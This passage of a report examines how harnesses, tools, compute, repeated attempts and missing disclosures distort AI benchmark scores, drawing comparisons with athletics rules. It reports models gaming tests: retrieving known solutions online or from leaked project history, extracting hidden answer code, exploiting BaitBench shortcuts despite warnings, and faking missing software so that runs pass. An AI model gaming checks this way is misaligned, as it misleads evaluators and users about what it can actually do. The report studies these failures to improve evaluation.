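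That is only 0.2% of the runs, but seven of them were Kimi K3's, five in Pi and two in OpenCode. Kimi scored 1.7 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, which was the only statistically significant difference between harnesses for either Kimi or GLM-5.3. If Kimi had passed all seven tasks, the difference would have been about 1.2 points, so part of the apparent harness effect may come from a mismatch between two copies of Node.

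Infrastructure trouble can change which tasks an evaluation includes. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the test, so each model's score on all 500 could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range.

### In the task materials

The files that come with a benchmark sometimes contain answers to its test. One of the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, a customer-service test, shows the model worked examples before it starts. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report that some of these examples overlap with the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had already found the problem and left that harness out of their analysis. The overlap is in the file for the airline tasks, and neither group gives an estimate of how much it raises scores.

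Another flaw in tau-bench is easier to measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that an agent can pass 5 of the 115 shop tasks (4.3%) by doing nothing, because the correct outcome needs no reply and no change to the shop's database.

Answers on the web, such as the GitHub solutions that one model copied in SWE-bench Pro, have a much larger effect. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on that benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known solution in 63% of its successful runs. Usually it found the solution online, but in 9% of all runs it searched the project's history, which the test files included by mistake.

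Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all web access, and Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successful runs with a retrieved solution account for about 55 points of the original score, so the 14-point loss implies that Opus could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the answer. The estimate is rough because the auditor can make mistakes and blocking the web also removes legitimate help.

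Jain works for Cursor, which sells coding software and competes with some of the companies whose models it tested. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the finding more credible.

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when Jain closed the same routes. Leaving them open had little effect on scores until models became good at finding answers. An unchanged test condition that was acceptable last year can therefore inflate this year's scores.

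The version of the test files also matters. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later project history, but Cursor used copies made before that change. Two testers can therefore run a benchmark with the same name even though only one has the answers in its files.

### When the model takes a shortcut

A model can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. The weakness counts as assistance because it lies outside the model and can raise the model's score, but the model has to use it.

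METR encountered this problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

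The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheating run as a failure may underestimate Sol, which might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Counting these runs as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for such a capable model, so the middle interval is very wide. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success in both.

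METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If METR had published only one of the three figures, without the rule behind it, readers could have reached a very different conclusion.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take a shortcut when one is available. In each of its three tasks, an agent makes predictions from a table of data. In two of them, some examples in the public test closely match examples in the training data, so an agent can look up answers instead of learning the underlying pattern. In the third, the data contains no pattern, so an agent can beat chance only by fitting its predictions to the public answers. An agent that relied on a shortcut does much worse on a hidden test that doesn't offer one.

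Two AI judges examined each run, including its scores on both tests. On average, they classified 57.1% of the seven agents' runs as cheating. A third judge, from a model family that wasn't among the agents, classified 59.5% as cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's low rate partly reflects a lack of effort, since more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

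In half of the runs, the instructions asked for a high public score without warning against this kind of shortcut, so an agent that used one had arguably done what it was told. In the other half, the instructions explicitly warned against such methods, but the average cheating rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell much more than the others', from 62.2% to 37.8%. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the remaining cheating, because six of the seven agents usually showed signs of recognising the problem in the runs where they cheated.

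These rates don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because the researchers built a shortcut into every task. Even within BaitBench, the rate varied from 16.3% on the task without a pattern to 82.5% on one of the others. The results do show that telling models not to cheat isn't enough to make their scores comparable.

### What published results leave out

Readers could allow for many of these effects if they knew the test conditions, but published results often don't describe them. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which has two published scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because they came from different evaluation software, which nobody could have known from the numbers alone.

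Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after spending an afternoon trying and failing to explain a gap of about ten points between two reports on the same model and benchmark. They checked what 12 well-known benchmark papers disclose. Eight of the papers are about agents, and four are about older tests that need no agent.

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money used to run the models. None fully specified the harness, although seven described part of it. Only two of the 12 papers met the audit's standard for describing how the models ran, which includes reporting the number of attempts per task.

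A paper earned full marks for the harness only if it included a digital fingerprint of the exact test environment, because a named version can change later. One auditor did all the scoring. The papers introduced benchmarks rather than new models, so the counts don't measure how often company announcements leave out the same details.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 results, each for one model on one measure of a benchmark, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

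In 180 cases, both the model's developer and an outside tester reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside testers' reports contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' reports contained none.

Software collected much of this data automatically, so a blank entry means only that a setting didn't reach the database. The setting may still have been published. Automatic collection could miss a detail like OpenAI's footnote about GPT-6 Astra's harness, for example. But people who compare scores usually rely on tables and databases, so they wouldn't see a setting that was left out this way.

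Independent results could reveal some of the hidden differences but are rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

The number of runs deserves more attention. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus note in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers report a score from a single run per task. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. A tester who published the best of several runs without disclosing it could therefore gain as much as Anthropic's model gained from unlimited memory.

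### Remedies and their gaps

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that nobody should compare agents' scores unless the harness is public. Testers would either use one harness for every model or try each model in several and report how much the scores vary. That would deal with the harness but with few of the other kinds of help. Evaluators already use several more specific remedies:

| Remedy | What it provides | What it leaves uncovered |
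|---|---|---|
| Configuration files (ARC Prize) | The model's name, reasoning level, token limit and any extra tools | What the provider does with each request |
| Replays (ARC Prize) | Every move the model made in a game | The private reasoning behind the moves |
| Public logs (Dan and colleagues) | A step-by-step record of all 5,778 runs in the harness comparison | Anything on the provider's servers |
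| Blocked web access (Dan and colleagues) | A test in which the model can't look up the solution | Solutions the model memorised in training |
| Agreements not to keep test data (ARC Prize) | Some protection for unpublished tasks | Leaks that the tester can't see |

Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and there can be thousands. Jain needed an AI model to check 731 logs, and that model's judgements also need checking.

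Blocking the web can also lead to new shortcuts. When models in SWE-Bench Pro V2 couldn't download a piece of software, some of them made a fake version of it. These runs passed when the grader used the same machine as the model. In their main tests, Dan and colleagues therefore copied only the model's changes to the project into a clean container and graded them there. The runs with fakes then failed. The harness comparison had not used a clean container, which would probably have prevented the 13 crashes as well. This method can't catch a fake that is part of the submitted changes, so the researchers also inspect the changes.

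ARC Prize accepts that its semi-private tasks may gradually leak, because every test sends them to a company's servers. It watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games over time, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

Test settings are scattered across papers, websites and log files, a separate problem that common reporting formats address. Batzner and colleagues designed one such format, Every Eval Ever, with standard fields for who ran the test, which provider supplied the model, what settings were used and how to read the score. By May 2026, its public database held more than 200,000 results. If two testers report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both.

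The format accepts incomplete records, and the full record of each task is optional. A stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, but under this one a result can comply with the format and still lack the information a reader needs. Reuel and colleagues try to make such gaps visible with Evaluation Cards, which draw on the same database and list the missing settings in plain language for non-specialists.

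Moghadasi and Ghaderi would rather have the harness record the settings itself at the end of every run. They have published additions of about 30 lines of code that do this for two existing harnesses. Automatic records would prevent many accidental omissions, since nobody would have to remember to fill in a form. But the program that checks these records looks only for missing entries and entries of the wrong type, so it would accept a temperature of 999, far outside the range that models use.

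## Whether the sprint rules can be applied to AI results

Labelling carries over from sprinting to AI testing much better than exclusion or correction. An evaluator can exclude tools by switching them off, but harnesses and inference compute have no natural limit. A fixed correction fails even for a single model on a single test.

### Five conditions behind the wind limit

The wind limit of 2.0 m/s works because everyone agrees what zero wind means, a single number describes the wind, an official measures it, it helps every runner by a similar amount, and no runner controls it. Help given to AI models meets few of these conditions.

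| Condition | Harness | Tools | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed zero | No, since long tasks need some harness | Yes, with every tool off | No, since every answer takes computation |
| One number to measure | No | No, only a list of tools | No, but tokens, dollars and minutes each give part of the picture |
| An official who measures it | Only if the evaluator runs the test | Only if the evaluator runs the test | Partly, since the provider's servers do the work |
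| A similar effect on every competitor | No | No | No |
| Outside the competitor's control | No | No | No |

Among forms of assistance, tools come closest to having a zero point, like still air in sprinting. For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gives the model a puzzle and the model returns a grid, with no tools or agent harness. This is possible because the model can give its whole answer in one reply, which it can't do in a game of ARC-AGI-3.

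Unlike still air, a harness also goes out of date, and one that suits this year's models could hold back next year's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an agent design that keeps the harness separate from the model because the assumptions in a harness become outdated faster than models improve.

OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness held its model back, much as a headwind slows a runner. Athletics records give no credit for a headwind, and nobody thinks this unfair, because a sprinter who meets a headwind in one race may have a tailwind in the next. But a model runs in the same harness every time, so a low score in a minimal harness is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, although a high score is strong evidence that it can.

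Whether competitors control the assistance they receive matters most when the rule sets a limit. A sprinter can choose a stadium known for fast times but can't arrange a tailwind of 1.9 m/s, so few marks land just under the limit by design. AI developers can design a harness to use all the assistance a limit allows. A related concern led ARC Prize to keep custom harnesses off its official leaderboard at first. According to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into building a system for the test. The technology site Noqta notes that if every company brought its own harness, critics could object that the leaderboard measured "engineering budgets rather than models".

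Requiring everyone to use the same harness doesn't remove this problem, because developers can train a model to suit that harness. Li and colleagues cite a project called Polar, which trained a model inside existing harnesses by rewarding successful attempts. This raised the model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness from the model's own maker, and by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex. The gain was probably smaller in Qwen Code because the model was already adapted to it. In another study they cite, agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when their tools changed.

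Sprinters also train for a fixed condition, a flat straight with starting blocks, which is acceptable because the aim is to run that race well. A benchmark, however, is supposed to indicate how a model will do at other work. ARC Prize's hidden games keep developers from learning the answers, but its harness code is public, so they can still learn the interface. One safeguard would be to run each model again in a second, unpublished harness that does the same job in a different format. A much lower score in the second harness would suggest that the model had learned the first harness rather than the skill.

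### Who would set a limit

World Athletics could settle on a wind limit of 2.0 m/s with little evidence because it alone keeps the sport's world records. In AI, each benchmark's organiser can set a limit for its own list. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from ARC Prize's own testing on hidden tasks, which is the nearest thing in AI to ratifying a record.

Exclusion works well in ARC Prize's yearly competition. Entrants submit complete systems that can run offline, and these all run under the same strict computing limits. No provider's server is involved, so no system can get help from one. In the 2026 results that Faisal reports, the research team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored a similar 70.3% in the Standard harness, but the competition used different games and far less computing, so the scores don't show that the two systems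 are equally good.

For commercial models, the choice of limit would also decide which company ranks first. On ARC-AGI-3 in December, Anthropic would have come first if only Standard results counted, and OpenAI would have if adapter results counted too. The delegates who set the wind limit in 1936 also seem to have considered which marks would remain valid, but they were not deciding between two companies.

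ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, so it must guard against the suspicion that it favours one of them. Its testing policy gives donors no say over tests or publication. Staff and board members with an interest in a company, such as shares or a job offer, must stay out of decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the policy but not each result. These safeguards are sensible, but they would face much more pressure if ARC Prize had to declare one company's score ineligible.

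A numerical limit on harnesses would be hard to write because a higher count of tools or retries doesn't mean more help. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with Pi's four tools than with another harness's 26. The remaining option is to exclude certain kinds of help regardless of how much they add, as athletics does with equipment.

### Shoes and pacemakers

The rules on shoes and pacemakers are a better model for AI than the wind limit, because runners choose their shoes and organisers arrange pacemakers, much as developers choose a harness.

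Under World Athletics' rules since November 2024, soles can be at most 20 millimetres thick on track shoes and 40 on road shoes. A shoe may contain only one rigid plate or similar structure. Manufacturers must submit new designs for approval, and athletes can race in a prototype for only a limited period and not at the Olympics or the world championships. The rules restrict how companies build shoes but include no estimate of how much time a shoe saves, which differs from runner to runner. Results in approved shoes carry no label.

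François Chollet draws a similar line between general API settings and harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize also requires outside systems seeking verification to use only APIs that are sold publicly. Like the shoe rules, these conditions stop one competitor from having private equipment, but they don't make the equipment equally helpful to everyone. Approved shoes differ so little that results don't need a shoe label, but ARC Prize's adapter made such a large difference to Astra's score that the score does need a label.

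Pacemakers' help can be too specialised for a run to count as a record. On 12 October 2019, Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya ran the marathon distance in Vienna in 1:59:40, about two minutes faster than his official world record at the time. Forty-one pacemakers took turns running in formation around him, behind a car that projected the pace onto the road, and helpers brought him drinks. The run couldn't count as a record because it wasn't an open race and pacemakers joined partway through. Ordinary marathons also have pacemakers, but they start with everyone else, and other runners can follow them.

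High scores from elaborate harnesses are real, as Kipchoge's time is. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its open-source harness, compared with 30.16% officially. Strands almost certainly used the public games, since outsiders don't have the semi-private ones, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. The Next Web mentions an Nvidia harness with which the same model also cleared every level.

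The comparison stops being useful after the event, because a marathon runner can't take the Vienna arrangements to next month's race in Berlin, while anyone can download an open-source harness and use it the same day. Specialised help in AI can quickly become standard, so a ban would need regular revision. The useful test is whether the harness also works on tasks its builders never saw.

Women's road-running records are another precedent that fits AI closely. Men can pace women in mixed races, so World Athletics keeps separate women's records for mixed and women-only races. It doesn't try to calculate how much time the pacing saved. ARC Prize's two columns work the same way, and a reader can compare results within either column without a formula.

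### Why no single correction fits

Wind corrections are good enough to use for re-ranking sprint times. According to SportsMax, the magazine *Track & Field News* ranked women's 100-metre times after adjusting them for wind and altitude. Elaine Thompson-Herah of Jamaica won the 2021 Olympic final in 10.61 seconds with a 0.6 m/s headwind, and ran 10.54 with a 0.9 m/s tailwind later that summer. The adjusted times are 10.57 and 10.60, which makes the Olympic run slightly better.

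Even a simple correction can confuse people. SportsMax suggests that Shelly-Ann Fraser-Pryce's 10.60 in Lausanne, run with a tailwind of 1.7 m/s, would correct to about 10.61, her best adjusted time, or better. But removing the help of a tailwind makes a time slower, and Mureika's formula gives about 10.7.

The equivalent correction for GPT-6 Astra would be the gap between its Standard score and its score with the adapter on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's results, that gap ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort and averages about 54 across all six settings. Adding the average to the Standard score at maximum effort gives 116%, which is impossible. At low effort it gives 71%, but Astra actually scored 98.0% with the adapter.

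Points may be the wrong unit, because no score can exceed 100%. An alternative is odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%. The adapter multiplies Astra's odds by about 42 at maximum effort, 230 at low effort and 820 at high effort. The last figure is very sensitive to small changes in the score, and would have been about 160 if the adapter score at high effort had been 99.5% instead of 99.9%. Switching to odds therefore doesn't produce a stable correction either, and odds are only a rough tool here because the scores measure efficiency as well as success.

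A correction calculated from Astra would also be wrong for other models. Adding its 35.9 points to the December Standard scores would give Gemini 4 Argon 85.7%, although it scored 97.5% with the adapter, and would give Claude Fable 5.2 an impossible 117%.

The effect of a harness also varies by test. The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when it moved from the OpenHands harness to Pi, based on scores from Li and colleagues. TUA-Bench covers general command-line use, ALE-CLI covers professional work, and Terminal-Bench 4 has the hard command-line tasks discussed earlier.

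| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −7.0 | −2.9 | −27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +4.4 | +4.6 | +11.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | −9.3 | −3.9 | −9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +8.2 | +8.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.1 | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| **Average** | −0.5 | +0.6 | −4.4 |

On the first two tests, the average change is less than a point, so a correction based on it would barely alter the scores and would leave errors of up to 9 points for individual models. The direction of the effect looks steadier than its size, since Claude and GLM lost points on all three tests and GPT gained on all three. But each score comes from one run per task, so chance explains some of these differences. An evaluator could safely say only that Pi tends to help GPT and not Claude.

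### When statistical adjustment works

One well-known AI ranking does correct its results. On the website LMArena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of headings, lists and bold text. In 2024 the site introduced style control, which estimates this preference from the votes and removes it from the ranking. In simplified form, the model behind it is:

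log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × (style of A − style of B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Style stands for measurements such as answer length, and c is the weight voters give it. A computer finds the strengths and c that best fit all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, so most of A's lead came from length.

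For this adjustment to work, the models' styles must overlap. If A always wrote long answers and B always wrote short ones, the votes between them alone couldn't separate a preference for length from a preference for A. Voters must also reward length about equally whichever model wrote the answer. Finally, length has to be something the ranking should ignore. If people prefer a longer answer because it explains more, the adjustment takes away credit the model deserved.

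An evaluator could put the harness into the equation in place of style. If a harness gave every model the same boost, the calculation would remove it fully. If every model had used that harness, the ranking would need no correction, because an equal boost leaves the order unchanged. Hardy and colleagues build their analysis on the fact that an equal boost cancels when they compare models, while a boost that only some models receive does not.

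The overlap is often missing as well. One of the benchmarks they study is USACO, a set of competitive programming problems. It has results for 13 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, but only one of them ran in both harnesses. Any estimate of the difference between the harnesses from USACO alone depends on that model, and if the model happened to suit one harness unusually well, the correction would distort the other 12 models' scores. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, only 2 of 24 models ran in both harnesses.

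Combining benchmarks helps more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for a ranking meant to cover many kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75 on their scale from 0 to 1. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that adding benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because each one uses its own undisclosed harness and the harnesses' effects don't average out.

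The two positions can be reconciled, because correcting results for the harness requires labelling them first. Hardy and colleagues had data that named the harness for every result, and the same models and harnesses appeared on several benchmarks. They could therefore estimate the harness effects together instead of assuming they would cancel out. If nobody had recorded the harness, no calculation could have recovered it.

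### A labelled record for GPT-6 Astra

A label should tell readers which other results they can fairly compare with this one. Here is a full record for one of Astra's scores:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness | Standard |
| Tools | No code execution or web search |
| Reasoning effort | Max |
| Attempts | One run |
| Cost | $26,098 for the run, at retail prices |
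| Run by | ARC Prize, September 2026 |

A results list could shorten this to "62.7% S (max, no tools, 1 run, $26,098, ARC Prize)". That is longer than a sprinter's "9.67w (4.1)", but it still fits on one line.

In athletics, a time with no wind reading can't be a record. Similarly, an AI result that doesn't name its harness shouldn't be ranked. Astra scored 98.6% in the other harness at the same reasoning effort, so a reader who didn't know the harness couldn't tell which column the result belonged in. The result could still stay on the page as a fact about one test.

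Changing the effort setting moved Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the adapter. A rule that always requires reporting the setting is still better than one that depends on the harness, because nobody knows in advance where the setting will matter.

The number of attempts is just as important. Suppose a model has an equal chance of scoring 60 or 90 on any game, so that its average is 75. If the tester reruns each game with a score below 80 once and keeps the better result, the average rises to 82.5 although the model hasn't changed. Zeng and colleagues used a rule of this kind for their Schema harness and disclosed it. Their best score, about 99%, came from two models. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first and then ran Claude Fable 5 on the games where Opus did poorly, so a record naming only one model would have been wrong.

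A missing cost figure is less serious. The score remains usable because the other fields describe how the model ran. But readers can't judge whether the result is affordable or notice signs of hidden extra computation. A milder penalty would be enough, like the points World Athletics deducts in its rankings when a mark has no wind reading.

The last field gives the tester and the date, which matter because companies sometimes change their published scores. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. The score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and OpenAI said it was looking into changing the figure back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often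 shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise one. A sprint result can also change after a review, but the governing body has to announce the change.

If a model doesn't produce a complete set of answers, ARC Prize already counts the remaining tasks as wrong. Counting missing settings against the competitor too would be harsh at first, since 96.5% of the results in the Evaluation Cards study lacked at least one basic setting. An organiser would have to apply the rule only to new results, or the ranking would be nearly empty.

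OpenAI might accept a record like this but object to leading with the Standard result, because ChatGPT and Codex retain the model's reasoning. But many people use OpenAI's models in other companies' products. OpenAI's launch page quotes a developer who was adding Astra to the harness of Devin, another coding agent, on the first day. Even Codex users got an updated harness when OpenAI released Astra.

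Customers therefore do not all use AI under the same conditions, and they can learn little about Devin from either ARC-AGI-3 score. If the record includes the harness, buyers can at least look for the result closest to their own use.

Reporters may still leave the label out, as they did with Astra's 99.9%, or keep it in a misleading form. The Next Web calls the Provider Adapter OpenAI's harness, although ARC Prize ran the tests. Buntz calls it a "custom adapter". Strands Agents calls it a "custom harness", which sounds like the kind Chollet doesn't allow. Faisal's article introduces it as "a special test setup".

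A fixed letter, S or P, would leave less room for rewording, especially if it were hard to separate from the score. ARC Prize has a badge that developers can display next to verified scores. Under its guidelines, the badge should be at least 30 pixels high but doesn't have to name the harness. Putting the letter inside the badge would keep the test condition beside the score wherever a company displayed the badge.
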